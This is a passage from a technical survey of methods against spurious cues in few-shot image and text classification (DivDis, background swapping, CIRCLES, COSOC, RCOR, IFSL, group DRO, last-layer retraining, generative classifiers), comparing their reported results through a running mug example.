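Uncertainty is only an indirect sign that two rules conflict. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced DivDis, a method that learns several rules and looks for pictures on which they give different answers. It needs a labelled training set and unlabelled pictures from the conditions in which the classifier will work:

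1. Train a network with two or more decision rules on top of one backbone. Each rule must classify the labelled pictures correctly.
2. At the same time, penalise the rules for giving related answers on the unlabelled pictures.
3. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the rules disagree most, and have a person label a few of them. The usual number in the experiments was 16.
4. Keep the rule that gets most of these right.

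The penalty is the mutual information between the answers of two rules, which measures how much one answer tells us about the other:

$$I=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled pictures to which the first rule gives answer a and the second gives answer b. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work, because the second rule could use the same feature as the first and reverse every answer. Such a pair has the highest possible mutual information. Another term in the training objective penalises a rule for putting nearly all the unlabelled pictures in one class.

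For the two mugs, suppose the unlabelled photographs show each mug equally often and a share m of them has the tables swapped. The mutual information between a shape rule and a table rule is then

$$I=1+m\log_2 m+(1-m)\log_2(1-m)$$

When the pool contains no swapped photographs, the mutual information between the shape rule and the table rule is 1 bit, the same as for two identical rules, so the penalty does not help separate them. It is still 0.71 bits when the share of swapped photographs, m, is 0.05, and it falls to zero when m is 0.5. DivDis therefore works best when swapped photographs are common in the pool, whereas active learning may need only a few.

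Lee and colleagues tested DivDis under favourable conditions. They removed every mismatched picture from the Waterbirds training set but used unlabelled pictures, half of which were mismatched. Worst-group accuracy was 7.0% with ordinary training and 82.4% with DivDis. Training two networks separately and choosing between them with the same labels gave only 36.0%, because both had learned much the same rule. With four labels from the new conditions, DivDis did better than two methods that trained directly on 128 such labels. In a language inference task where negation words always indicated a contradiction, its worst-group accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 22.8% for ordinary training and 33.3% for guessing.

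Training several decision rules helped less when the intended feature was hard to learn. In one test, each image combined four small pictures, any of which could predict the class. With four rules, the best accuracy from a single picture was 99.4% for handwritten digits, 75.1% for house numbers, 66.1% for clothing and 53.4% for everyday objects. Guessing gives 50%, so the rules had barely learned to use the everyday objects, although training directly on them reached 68.7%. With two rules, the scores for all four features were lower. A user who doesn't know the predictive features won't know how many rules to train.

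The improvement on chest X-rays was also small. For patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, DivDis raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.737.

### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

If the cue is in the background, one can make counterexamples from existing pictures. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, do this in four steps:

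1. A person or another model marks which squares of a coarse grid contain the object in a few hundred pictures. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 pictures in a little over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these pictures to find the object in the rest of the training set.
3. A second network fills the hole that the object leaves in each background.
4. A program turns, resizes and moves the objects and pastes them onto randomly chosen backgrounds. The classifier learns from these composites, each labelled by its object.

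The table shows worst-group accuracy on new combinations of object and background. The Waterbirds training set has no mismatched pictures. The dog and vehicle pictures are computer-generated, and the researchers took their marks from SAM3, a large model that outlines named objects. The first three dog tests have one main background per breed, plus a shared background in a tenth of the training pictures. The other three dog tests have two usual backgrounds per breed.

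| Task | Ordinary training | Background swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 33.4% | 92.2% |
| Dogs, one main background, easy | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Dogs, one main background, medium | 34.5% | 72.5% |
| Dogs, one main background, hard | 71.7% | 81.4% |
| Dogs, two backgrounds, easy | 81.1% | 92.6% |
| Dogs, two backgrounds, medium | 50.7% | 78.0% |
| Dogs, two backgrounds, hard | 51.3% | 64.3% |
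| Vehicles | 9.5% | 87.2% |

Swapping helped in every case except the first dog test, where ordinary training already did well. On Waterbirds, it also beat an older editing method, which used exact outlines of the birds and reached 79.1%.

In the same study, Roder and Schweighofer found that keeping the 240 mismatched pictures in the Waterbirds training set, about 5% of the total, raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 33.4% to 74.9%. Without those pictures, generic edits such as blending pictures together, pasting in rectangles from other pictures and changing the colours lowered it from 33.4% to 15.9%. More variety in the training pictures therefore isn't enough if it leaves the link between cue and class intact.

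The edits don't have to look realistic. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour instead of a generated background lowered accuracy by only about two points. Mistakes in finding the object mattered more. Roder and Schweighofer tested this with marks computed from exact outlines of the birds. When they marked only squares that the bird filled completely, accuracy fell sharply, presumably because the program cut off parts of the bird and left them in the background. Marking too much did little harm, although a strip of the old background then stays attached to the object.

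The composites can also show objects in impossible places or at the wrong size. This didn't lower accuracy much in these tests, but Roder and Schweighofer warn that it might cause new mistakes in medicine or other critical uses. The method can't remove cues on the object itself. If one mug was always photographed in evening light, its cut-out will still show that light when it is pasted onto a new table.

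For a support set, one could cut out the objects by hand instead of using the detector. Ten mug photographs would give 100 combinations of cut-out and background, half of them mismatched. In the simple two-feature example, the prototypes computed from these pictures would no longer depend on the table. This would require no new photographs, but the pictures would still include only two tables, and the experiments above used thousands of original training pictures.

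### Counterfactual examples in a prompt

Vision-language models can learn from labelled pictures in the prompt. A common way to choose these examples is to retrieve the pictures most similar to the new one, but for a mug on the oak desk, this would probably retrieve more mugs on the oak desk. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning*, add pictures that differ in a feature that may decide the answer. Their method, CIRCLES, works as follows:

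1. The model lists the features that seem decisive for the new picture, such as the pattern on a bird's belly.
2. It writes a description of the same picture with one of these features changed, for example to a plain belly.
3. CLIP searches a labelled collection for pictures that match the description.
4. The prompt includes 16 pictures found in this way and the 16 pictures most similar to the original, all with their labels.

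These are existing photographs, so other features usually change too. The table compares CIRCLES with a prompt containing the 32 most similar pictures, on a collection of bird species.

| Model | 32 most similar pictures | CIRCLES |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 65.4% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 72.3% | 74.9% |
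| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 82.2% | 82.2% |

The smaller model in each family gained more from CIRCLES. The gains also grew when there were fewer pictures to choose from. After Xiong and colleagues removed three quarters of the collection, the relative improvement rose from 10% to 16% for the smaller Gemma and from 0.9% to 4.3% for the larger one.

These are ordinary test scores, so they don't show that CIRCLES reduces reliance on superficial cues, though in principle it could. For a straight mug on oak, a description that changes only the mug's shape might retrieve a round mug on oak, which contradicts the table rule. But the labelled collection must contain such a picture, and the model must recognise shape as a decisive feature. If the model lists the tabletop instead, the search may return a straight mug on a white table, which would also be a useful counterexample, or a round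 mug on a white table, which would support the wrong rule.

### Saying which feature matters

With a language model, the user can also name the right feature. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, train models to follow such instructions, a method they call focus instruction tuning. One of their tasks is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, with the type of text as the cue. Suppose fiction goes with the answer "contradicts", and the second sentence of a fiction pair does follow from the first. The label in training then depends on the instruction:

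| Instruction | Training label |
|---|---|
| None | Follows |
| Focus on the relation between the sentences | Follows |
| Ignore the type of text | Follows |
| Focus on the type of text | Contradicts |

If the label were the same for every instruction, the model could learn the task while ignoring the instructions. The last row is there to prevent this, even though nobody wants that answer in practice.

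Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. When told to focus on the relation between the sentences or to ignore the type of text, the models answered more than 80% of questions correctly, even on new types of text. After learning to ignore six kinds of social stereotype in another task, the models ignored three others about as well when the instruction named them. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

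This training needs many examples labelled for both the cue and the class. In the text experiment, the researchers also balanced the training data so that the type of text did not predict the answer. Someone with a handful of examples in which the cue and class always agree has too few examples, and they are unbalanced, but that person could use a model already trained this way.

A model may also follow a correct instruction only partly. Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to ignore the background in Waterbirds pictures. It classified 86.5% of the pictures correctly overall but only 70.6% in the worst group, and it did much worse without the instruction. Some of the remaining mistakes may come from difficulty telling the birds apart, since the model had no labelled examples.

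Lamb and colleagues' main experiments always name the relevant feature or the cue under test, so they don't show what happens when an instruction leaves a cue out. In the table at the start of this section, "Ignore the table" excludes the tabletop rule, but the light still separates the mugs perfectly, so the model could rely on that instead. The instruction may then have little visible effect, just as reversing one of four planted cues barely changed the answers of the cat and dog networks. "Sort the mugs by shape" is safer because it also excludes cues that the user hasn't noticed, but it works only if the user knows which feature defines the class and the model can recognise it. Many few-shot classifiers, such as a linear layer on a frozen image backbone, can't take instructions.

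## Which changes to training or the decision rule reduce the fault?

If every support photograph fits both the right rule and a wrong one, a learning method can avoid the wrong rule only by preferring some kinds of rule to others. It might prefer rules about objects to rules about their surroundings, or rules that work equally well for every combination of class and cue. This helps only if the preference suits the cue.

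### Looking for what the pictures share

Luo and colleagues, whose cropping experiment showed that few-shot classifiers do better without the background, designed COSOC to find the objects automatically. It assumes that pictures of one class share the object and differ in their backgrounds. The first half of the algorithm trains the backbone on the base classes:

1. Train a first network on the base-class pictures by contrastive learning.
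2. Take 30 random crops of each picture and compute their features, scaled to length 1.
3. Group the crops of each class into clusters with similar features. Discard every cluster that has crops from fewer than half of the class's pictures, since it probably shows background.
4. Give each crop a foreground score, which is higher the closer the crop is to the centre of a remaining cluster.
5. Train the final backbone on a mixture of whole pictures and their three highest-scoring crops.

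For a crop with features v and remaining cluster centres z_j, the foreground score is

$$s=1-\frac{\min_j\lVert v-z_j\rVert}{\eta}$$

where η is the largest such distance in the class. The scores also determine the mixture. If a picture's three best crops score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, training uses the whole picture with probability 0.2 and the crops with probabilities 0.32, 0.24 and 0.24. Whole pictures stay in the mixture to prepare the network for busy scenes.

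The second half of COSOC is a decision rule for the few-shot task:

1. Take seven random crops of every support picture.
2. For each class, find the feature vector ω that best matches one crop from every picture, by maximising the sum below.
3. Set the matched crops aside and repeat until none are left, which gives seven vectors per class. With one shot, use the seven crops themselves.
4. Take seven crops of the query and pair them with the class's vectors, best match first.
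5. Add up the similarities, giving less weight to later vectors and later matches. The class with the highest total wins.

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_n\,\cos(\omega,v_{k,n})$$

Here v_{k,n} stands for the features of crop n of support picture k. The table shows how much each part contributed on mini-ImageNet.

| Version | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine classifier | 62.7% | 80.2% |
| With the new backbone training | 64.8% | 81.2% |
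| Also averaging several crops of each test picture | 67.2% | 82.8% |
| Full COSOC | 69.3% | 85.2% |
| New backbone with hand-cropped test pictures | 72.7% | 87.4% |

About a third of the total gain came from averaging several crops, which doesn't involve looking for the object. Searching for shared content added about two more points.

COSOC's assumption fails for the two mugs because the oak desk appears in all five photographs of the straight mug, which makes the desk as much a shared pattern as the mug. The benchmark tasks used randomly chosen support pictures, whose backgrounds usually differ, and the main comparison of methods on MetaCoCo doesn't include COSOC. The gains are therefore little evidence of how COSOC handles a cue that appears in every support picture.

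### Separating the object from its context

A detector that has already learned what objects look like doesn't need to compare the support pictures. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, use one to get two predictions for each picture, one from the object alone and one from the whole scene. Their method is called RCOR:

1. The detector OWLv2 draws boxes around possible objects. Each box gets a score w for how much it looks like an object of any kind.
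2. A classifier labels each cropped box, with confidence p. RCOR keeps the crop with the highest product w·p.
3. The classifier also labels the whole picture, with confidence p_whole.
4. RCOR accepts the crop's label if

$$w\,p>w_1\,p_{\text{whole}}$$

where w₁ is the highest box score in the picture. Otherwise it accepts the label for the whole picture.

The table compares the two predictions with the combined result. SigLIP2 used only the class names, while the other classifiers learned from labelled pictures. For the dogs and fungi, the researchers also trained the object classifier on cropped pictures. Spawrious contains computer-generated pictures of dogs whose usual backgrounds change between training and testing.

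| Classifier and test | Whole picture | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| ConvNeXt, ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP2, ObjectNet | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds (worst group) | 88.5% | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-50, Spawrious | 80.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| ConvNeXt, fungus species | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |

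Many fungi grow only in certain places, so their surroundings help identify them, and discarding the surroundings lowered accuracy. On ImageNet and ObjectNet, both classifiers did better with the combination than with the whole picture. But most of ConvNeXt's large gain on ObjectNet didn't depend on finding the object, since always cropping to the centre gave 37.5% accuracy. The detector mattered much more on pictures that an older network had misclassified, where accuracy was 10.4% with whole pictures, 13.8% with central crops and 30.0% with the detected object.

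On Spawrious, the combination did worse than the object alone, and the mug example suggests why. Suppose a prototype classifier turns its squared distances into probabilities in the usual way. For the straight mug on the white table, a crop that removes the table gives the right answer with 98% confidence, but the whole picture gives the wrong answer with nearly 100% confidence because the table value is so large. If that crop is also the box with the highest score, RCOR accepts the wrong answer, because it uses confidence to decide whether to trust the background, and here the confidence comes from the background.

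RCOR needs no information about the cue, and its simplest version needs no extra training. It also works without exceptions in the training data, so it is one of the few methods here that could help with ten matched photographs, but Janouskova and colleagues didn't test it with a few-shot support set. The detector can also pick the wrong object. On Hard ImageNet, a set of pictures in which objects are strongly correlated with their backgrounds, the combination lowered SigLIP2's accuracy from 74.4% to 73.1%.

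### Treating pretraining as a confounder

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, trace the fault to the backbone's earlier training. In their example, most of the support pictures of dogs show yellow grass. The backbone already recognises grass and colours well, so the classifier can easily use the grass as a feature, and it mistakes a lion on yellow grass for a dog. The researchers found that a stronger backbone raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on queries unlike the support pictures of their class.

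In statistics, a confounder is something that affects both a supposed cause and its effect. For example, age affects both how much people exercise and how healthy they are, so a fair comparison looks at people of similar age and then averages over the age groups. Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining plays the same part, because it shapes both the features of a picture and the way a classifier connects them with a class. Their method, IFSL, uses the corresponding formula, known as the backdoor adjustment:

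$$P(Y\mid do(X=x))=\sum_d P\big(Y\mid X=x,\,D=d,\,C=g(x,d)\big)\,P(D=d)$$

The left side is the probability of class Y if one could set the picture's features to x without changing anything else. D is the knowledge from pretraining, divided into pieces d, and g(x, d) describes the picture in terms of one piece. In practice, IFSL works as follows:

1. For each class that the backbone learned in pretraining, multiply the probability that the new picture belongs to it by that class's average features. Average the results over all these classes and append them to the picture's own features.
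2. Split the features into equal blocks, for example eight blocks of 64, and ignore values close to zero.
3. Make a prediction from each block.
4. Average the predictions, giving every block the same weight.

Averaging the blocks' probabilities limits how much one strong feature can affect the result. In the earlier example of the straight mug on the white table, with one block for shape and one for the table, the shape block gives the right class a probability of 98% and the table block gives it almost zero, so the average is 49%. The classifier is still wrong, but only narrowly, whereas the ordinary prototype classifier was almost certain of the wrong answer. Averaging would help less if several blocks contained information about the table.

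The causal interpretation is less convincing. Each person belongs to one age group, but every picture has all eight blocks of features, so comparing blocks is not like comparing people of the same age. Averaging several predictions often improves accuracy whether or not the causal interpretation is right. Dividing the pretraining data would be more natural, but *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) rejects the backdoor adjustment for its own problem because such data is often too large to access and divide.

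On mini-ImageNet, IFSL improved every method Yue and colleagues tried. For example, with a small backbone, it raised a linear layer's accuracy from 56.3% to 60.1% with one shot and from 76.4% to 78.0% with five. They also used heat maps to measure how much of the classifier's attention fell on the object. With five shots, this share rose only from 29.0% to 29.9%, so the accuracy gain probably didn't come from much greater attention to the object.

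Zhang and colleagues later tested IFSL on MetaCoCo, where objects appear in varied contexts, and found that it barely changed accuracy. With MAML, accuracy fell from 44.1% to 43.4% for one shot and rose from 54.0% to 55.0% for five. The table gives the changes on both collections in percentage points. MTL adapts a pretrained network to each task, and MatchingNet compares queries with the individual support examples.

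| Method with IFSL added | mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | MetaCoCo, 1-shot | mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | MetaCoCo, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | +2.8 | −0.7 | +5.5 | +1.0 |
| MTL | +2.7 | −0.4 | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| MatchingNet | +1.6 | +0.4 | +1.5 | −0.3 |

Most of the changes in score on MetaCoCo are within the margins of error, which are about half a point. MetaCoCo doesn't test only backgrounds, but its contexts vary so much that a method that removed the harmful influence of pretraining should have helped at least somewhat.

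### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a few exceptions have little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for each combination of class and cue and solve

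$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one example. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group:

1. Draw a training example and compute its loss.
2. Multiply its group's weight by e^(a·loss), where a is a small constant, then rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1.
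3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on this example, with a step proportional to its group's weight.
4. Repeat. Groups with high losses gain weight and influence training more.

Training to minimise the worst group's loss does little if the network can fit every training example, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is little left to reduce. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds under several kinds of regularisation.

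| Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty on large weights | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Much stronger penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Best settings on validation data | 63.7% | 91.4% |

With a strong penalty, the network can't fit every example. Ordinary training then fits the small groups poorly, whereas group DRO doesn't. The drop from 60.0% to 21.3% also agrees with Bombari and Mondelli's theory that a stronger penalty can increase reliance on a cue. The best settings for group DRO include an extra term, C/√n_g, which puts more weight on small groups because they are easier to overfit. With the strong penalty, this term alone raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. Average accuracy under the best settings was 93.5%, compared with 97.0% for ordinary training.

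Giving small groups more weight also works in some cases. It reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, but on a language inference task it reached 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4% and well below group DRO at 77.7%.

The main drawback of group DRO is that someone must label the cue as well as the class for every training example, and the groups must be chosen correctly. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) deliberately formed bad groups from photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and gender was the cue. In one group all the men had dark hair, and in the other all the women did. Giving more weight to either group corrects one false association but strengthens the other. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.1% with the correct groups to 42.9% with the bad ones, close to the 40.1% of ordinary training.

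Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by also weighting individual examples within each group, which raised the figure to 82.9%. They chose the settings using the correct group labels in the validation data, so the method still depends on those labels.

In the ten mug photographs, two of the four groups are empty. The larger loss of the other two does not measure how the classifier handles a mug on the wrong table, and a rule based on the table makes both losses zero. Even if one or two photographs break the pattern, a linear layer on a large backbone can usually fit the whole support set, so group DRO has the same difficulty as it did under the usual penalty.

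### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network may learn good core features and still give them too little weight. They trained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. The worst-group accuracy was only 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. This suggests a cheap correction:

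1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Assemble a smaller labelled set in which every combination of class and cue is equally common.
4. Train a new last layer on this balanced set.

For two classes labelled 1 and −1, the new layer minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot f(x_i)+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

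where f(x) stands for the frozen features. The first term rewards correct answers on the balanced set. The second sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and λ controls its strength. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, last layer retrained | Average, ordinary training | Average, last layer retrained |
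|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Language inference | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These results are close to those of group DRO, even though the method used no cue labels for the main training set. The balanced set came from the validation data, which most competing methods already used to choose their settings.

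Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network has lost. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment, in which each image paired a digit with another picture and networks didn't use the more complex half. When the digit always matched the class, retraining still recovered the harder feature well if the other picture showed a digit or clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the digit didn't match the class in 1% of the training images, retraining recovered the feature in all three cases. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore select features from every layer before retraining the classifier, and report better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

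Retraining the last layer also had a limited effect on networks that relied on texture. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. An ordinary ImageNet network followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the entire network on them raised it to 81.4%.

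A linear few-shot classifier on a frozen backbone already trains only its last layer, so the method's contribution there is the balanced data. LP-FT also trains the last layer separately, but on the ordinary examples. The data can't be balanced if nobody has a photograph of either mug on the other table.

If each mug has one exception, keeping one photograph of each combination leaves only two photographs per mug, which makes accidental cues much more likely. A prototype classifier can instead keep all the photographs and count each exception five times. This cancels the effect of the table, but the exception then makes up half of the prototype, along with anything odd about it.

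### Modelling the whole input

The usual classifier learns the probability of a class given the picture, and can stop improving once any feature separates the classes. A generative classifier instead learns how probable the whole picture is for each class. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, then use Bayes' theorem to choose a class:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

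Since p(x) is the same for every class, the answer is the class with the largest p(x | y)p(y). For images, they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures of a given class:

1. Add random noise to the new picture.
2. For each class, ask the model to predict the noise on the assumption that the picture belongs to that class.
3. Repeat with 100 different samples of noise.
4. If the classes are equally common, choose the one with the smallest average error.

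For text, a language model reads each class marker followed by the text, and the classifier picks the class that makes the words most probable. Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch and chose the settings by ordinary validation accuracy, without using knowledge of the cue. In the table, the harder test uses the worst group for the birds, hair and comments, a new hospital for the tissue, and the worst region in later years for the satellite pictures.

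| Task | Ordinary test, standard | Ordinary test, generative | Harder test, standard | Harder test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tumour tissue | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite pictures | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did better on every harder test, although it lost almost 11 points on the ordinary test for the comments. For hair colour, a standard classifier trained on equal samples from both classes reached 68.9%, nearly as good as the generative one. The large gain on Waterbirds depended partly on a pretrained network that compressed the pictures first. Worst-group accuracy was 61.7% with a simple compression method fitted only to the Waterbirds pictures.

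Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the generative model learning from every example throughout training, because it can always describe an example better. Once a standard classifier can label most examples with the help of a cue, those examples hardly affect it any more, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis. Measurements on the toxic comments supported this explanation, as the training signal from examples with the usual cue soon vanished for the standard classifier but not for the generative one.

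The benefit of generative classifiers seems to come from modelling the words separately for each class, rather than from model size or word prediction alone. Larger standard image classifiers did no better on Waterbirds. When a text classifier was trained to predict both the words and the class, its worst-group accuracy stayed at about 35%, compared with 61.4% for the generative version of the same network.

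The experiment with synthetic data is the closest to few-shot learning. The cue matched the class 90% of the time, and about a thousand other features were pure noise. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, gave the cue almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression gave it substantial weight until it had thousands. But when the core feature varied more within each class, logistic regression did better than linear discriminant analysis, both on the ordinary test and on examples where the cue didn't match the class.

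Linear discriminant analysis favours features that are consistent within a class. If the features vary independently, it gives each one a weight proportional to

$$w_j=\frac{\mu_j^{+}-\mu_j^{-}}{\sigma_j^2}$$

where μ_j⁺ and μ_j⁻ are the feature's averages in the two classes and σ_j² is its variance within a class. Suppose 90% of many mug photographs show the usual table. The table value is usually 3 for the straight mug but sometimes −3, so its variance is large, at 3.24. If the shape value has a standard deviation of 0.15, the shape gets about 60 times as much weight as the table, and the classifier is right about a straight mug on the white table. A prototype classifier would still get it wrong.

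In the ten original photographs, though, the table never varies within a class. If the table and shape are equally consistent, the generative classifier again gives the table three times the weight of the shape, and it fails too. Giving more weight to consistent features helps only when the training data includes exceptions, as Waterbirds and the synthetic data do.

The method also needs a lot of computation. Training each diffusion model took about three days on one graphics processor, and classifying each query in a 5-way task with 100 noise samples per class would take 500 passes through the network. Li and colleagues say that running such classifiers currently takes too much computation to be practical. The text version needs only one pass per class.

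### What does each method need?

| Method | What it needs | Tested with few labels? | Waterbirds worst group, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSOC | Many base-class pictures, and support pictures with varied backgrounds | Yes, with 1 and 5 shots | Not tested |
| RCOR | An object detector | No | 88.5%, 91.4% |
| IFSL | The backbone, its original classifier and its class averages | Yes, with 1 and 5 shots | Not tested |
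| Group DRO | A cue label for every training example, and some exceptions | No | 63.7%, 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | A labelled set with every combination equally common | No | 74.9%, 92.9% |
| Generative classifier | Some exceptions and a lot of computing | Only on synthetic data | 32.2%, 79.4% |

The Waterbirds scores don't rank the methods fairly. The scores before each change was applied differ by 56 points, because the generative experiment trained its network from scratch, the others started with a pretrained network, and RCOR used a corrected version of the collection. The training set is also far larger than a few-shot one, with 4,795 pictures. Even its smallest group has 56, more than most support sets have in total.

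COSOC and IFSL have proper few-shot results, but neither has been clearly shown to help when the support examples share a cue. SpurAudio tested that situation, and Proto-LP, which classifies a whole batch of recordings together, nearly closed the gap with a good backbone. With only the ten mug photographs, the most practical change is probably to crop both the support and query pictures with a detector and ignore the whole-picture prediction. This would remove most of the table, but not differences in lighting, camera or anything else between the two sets of photographs.
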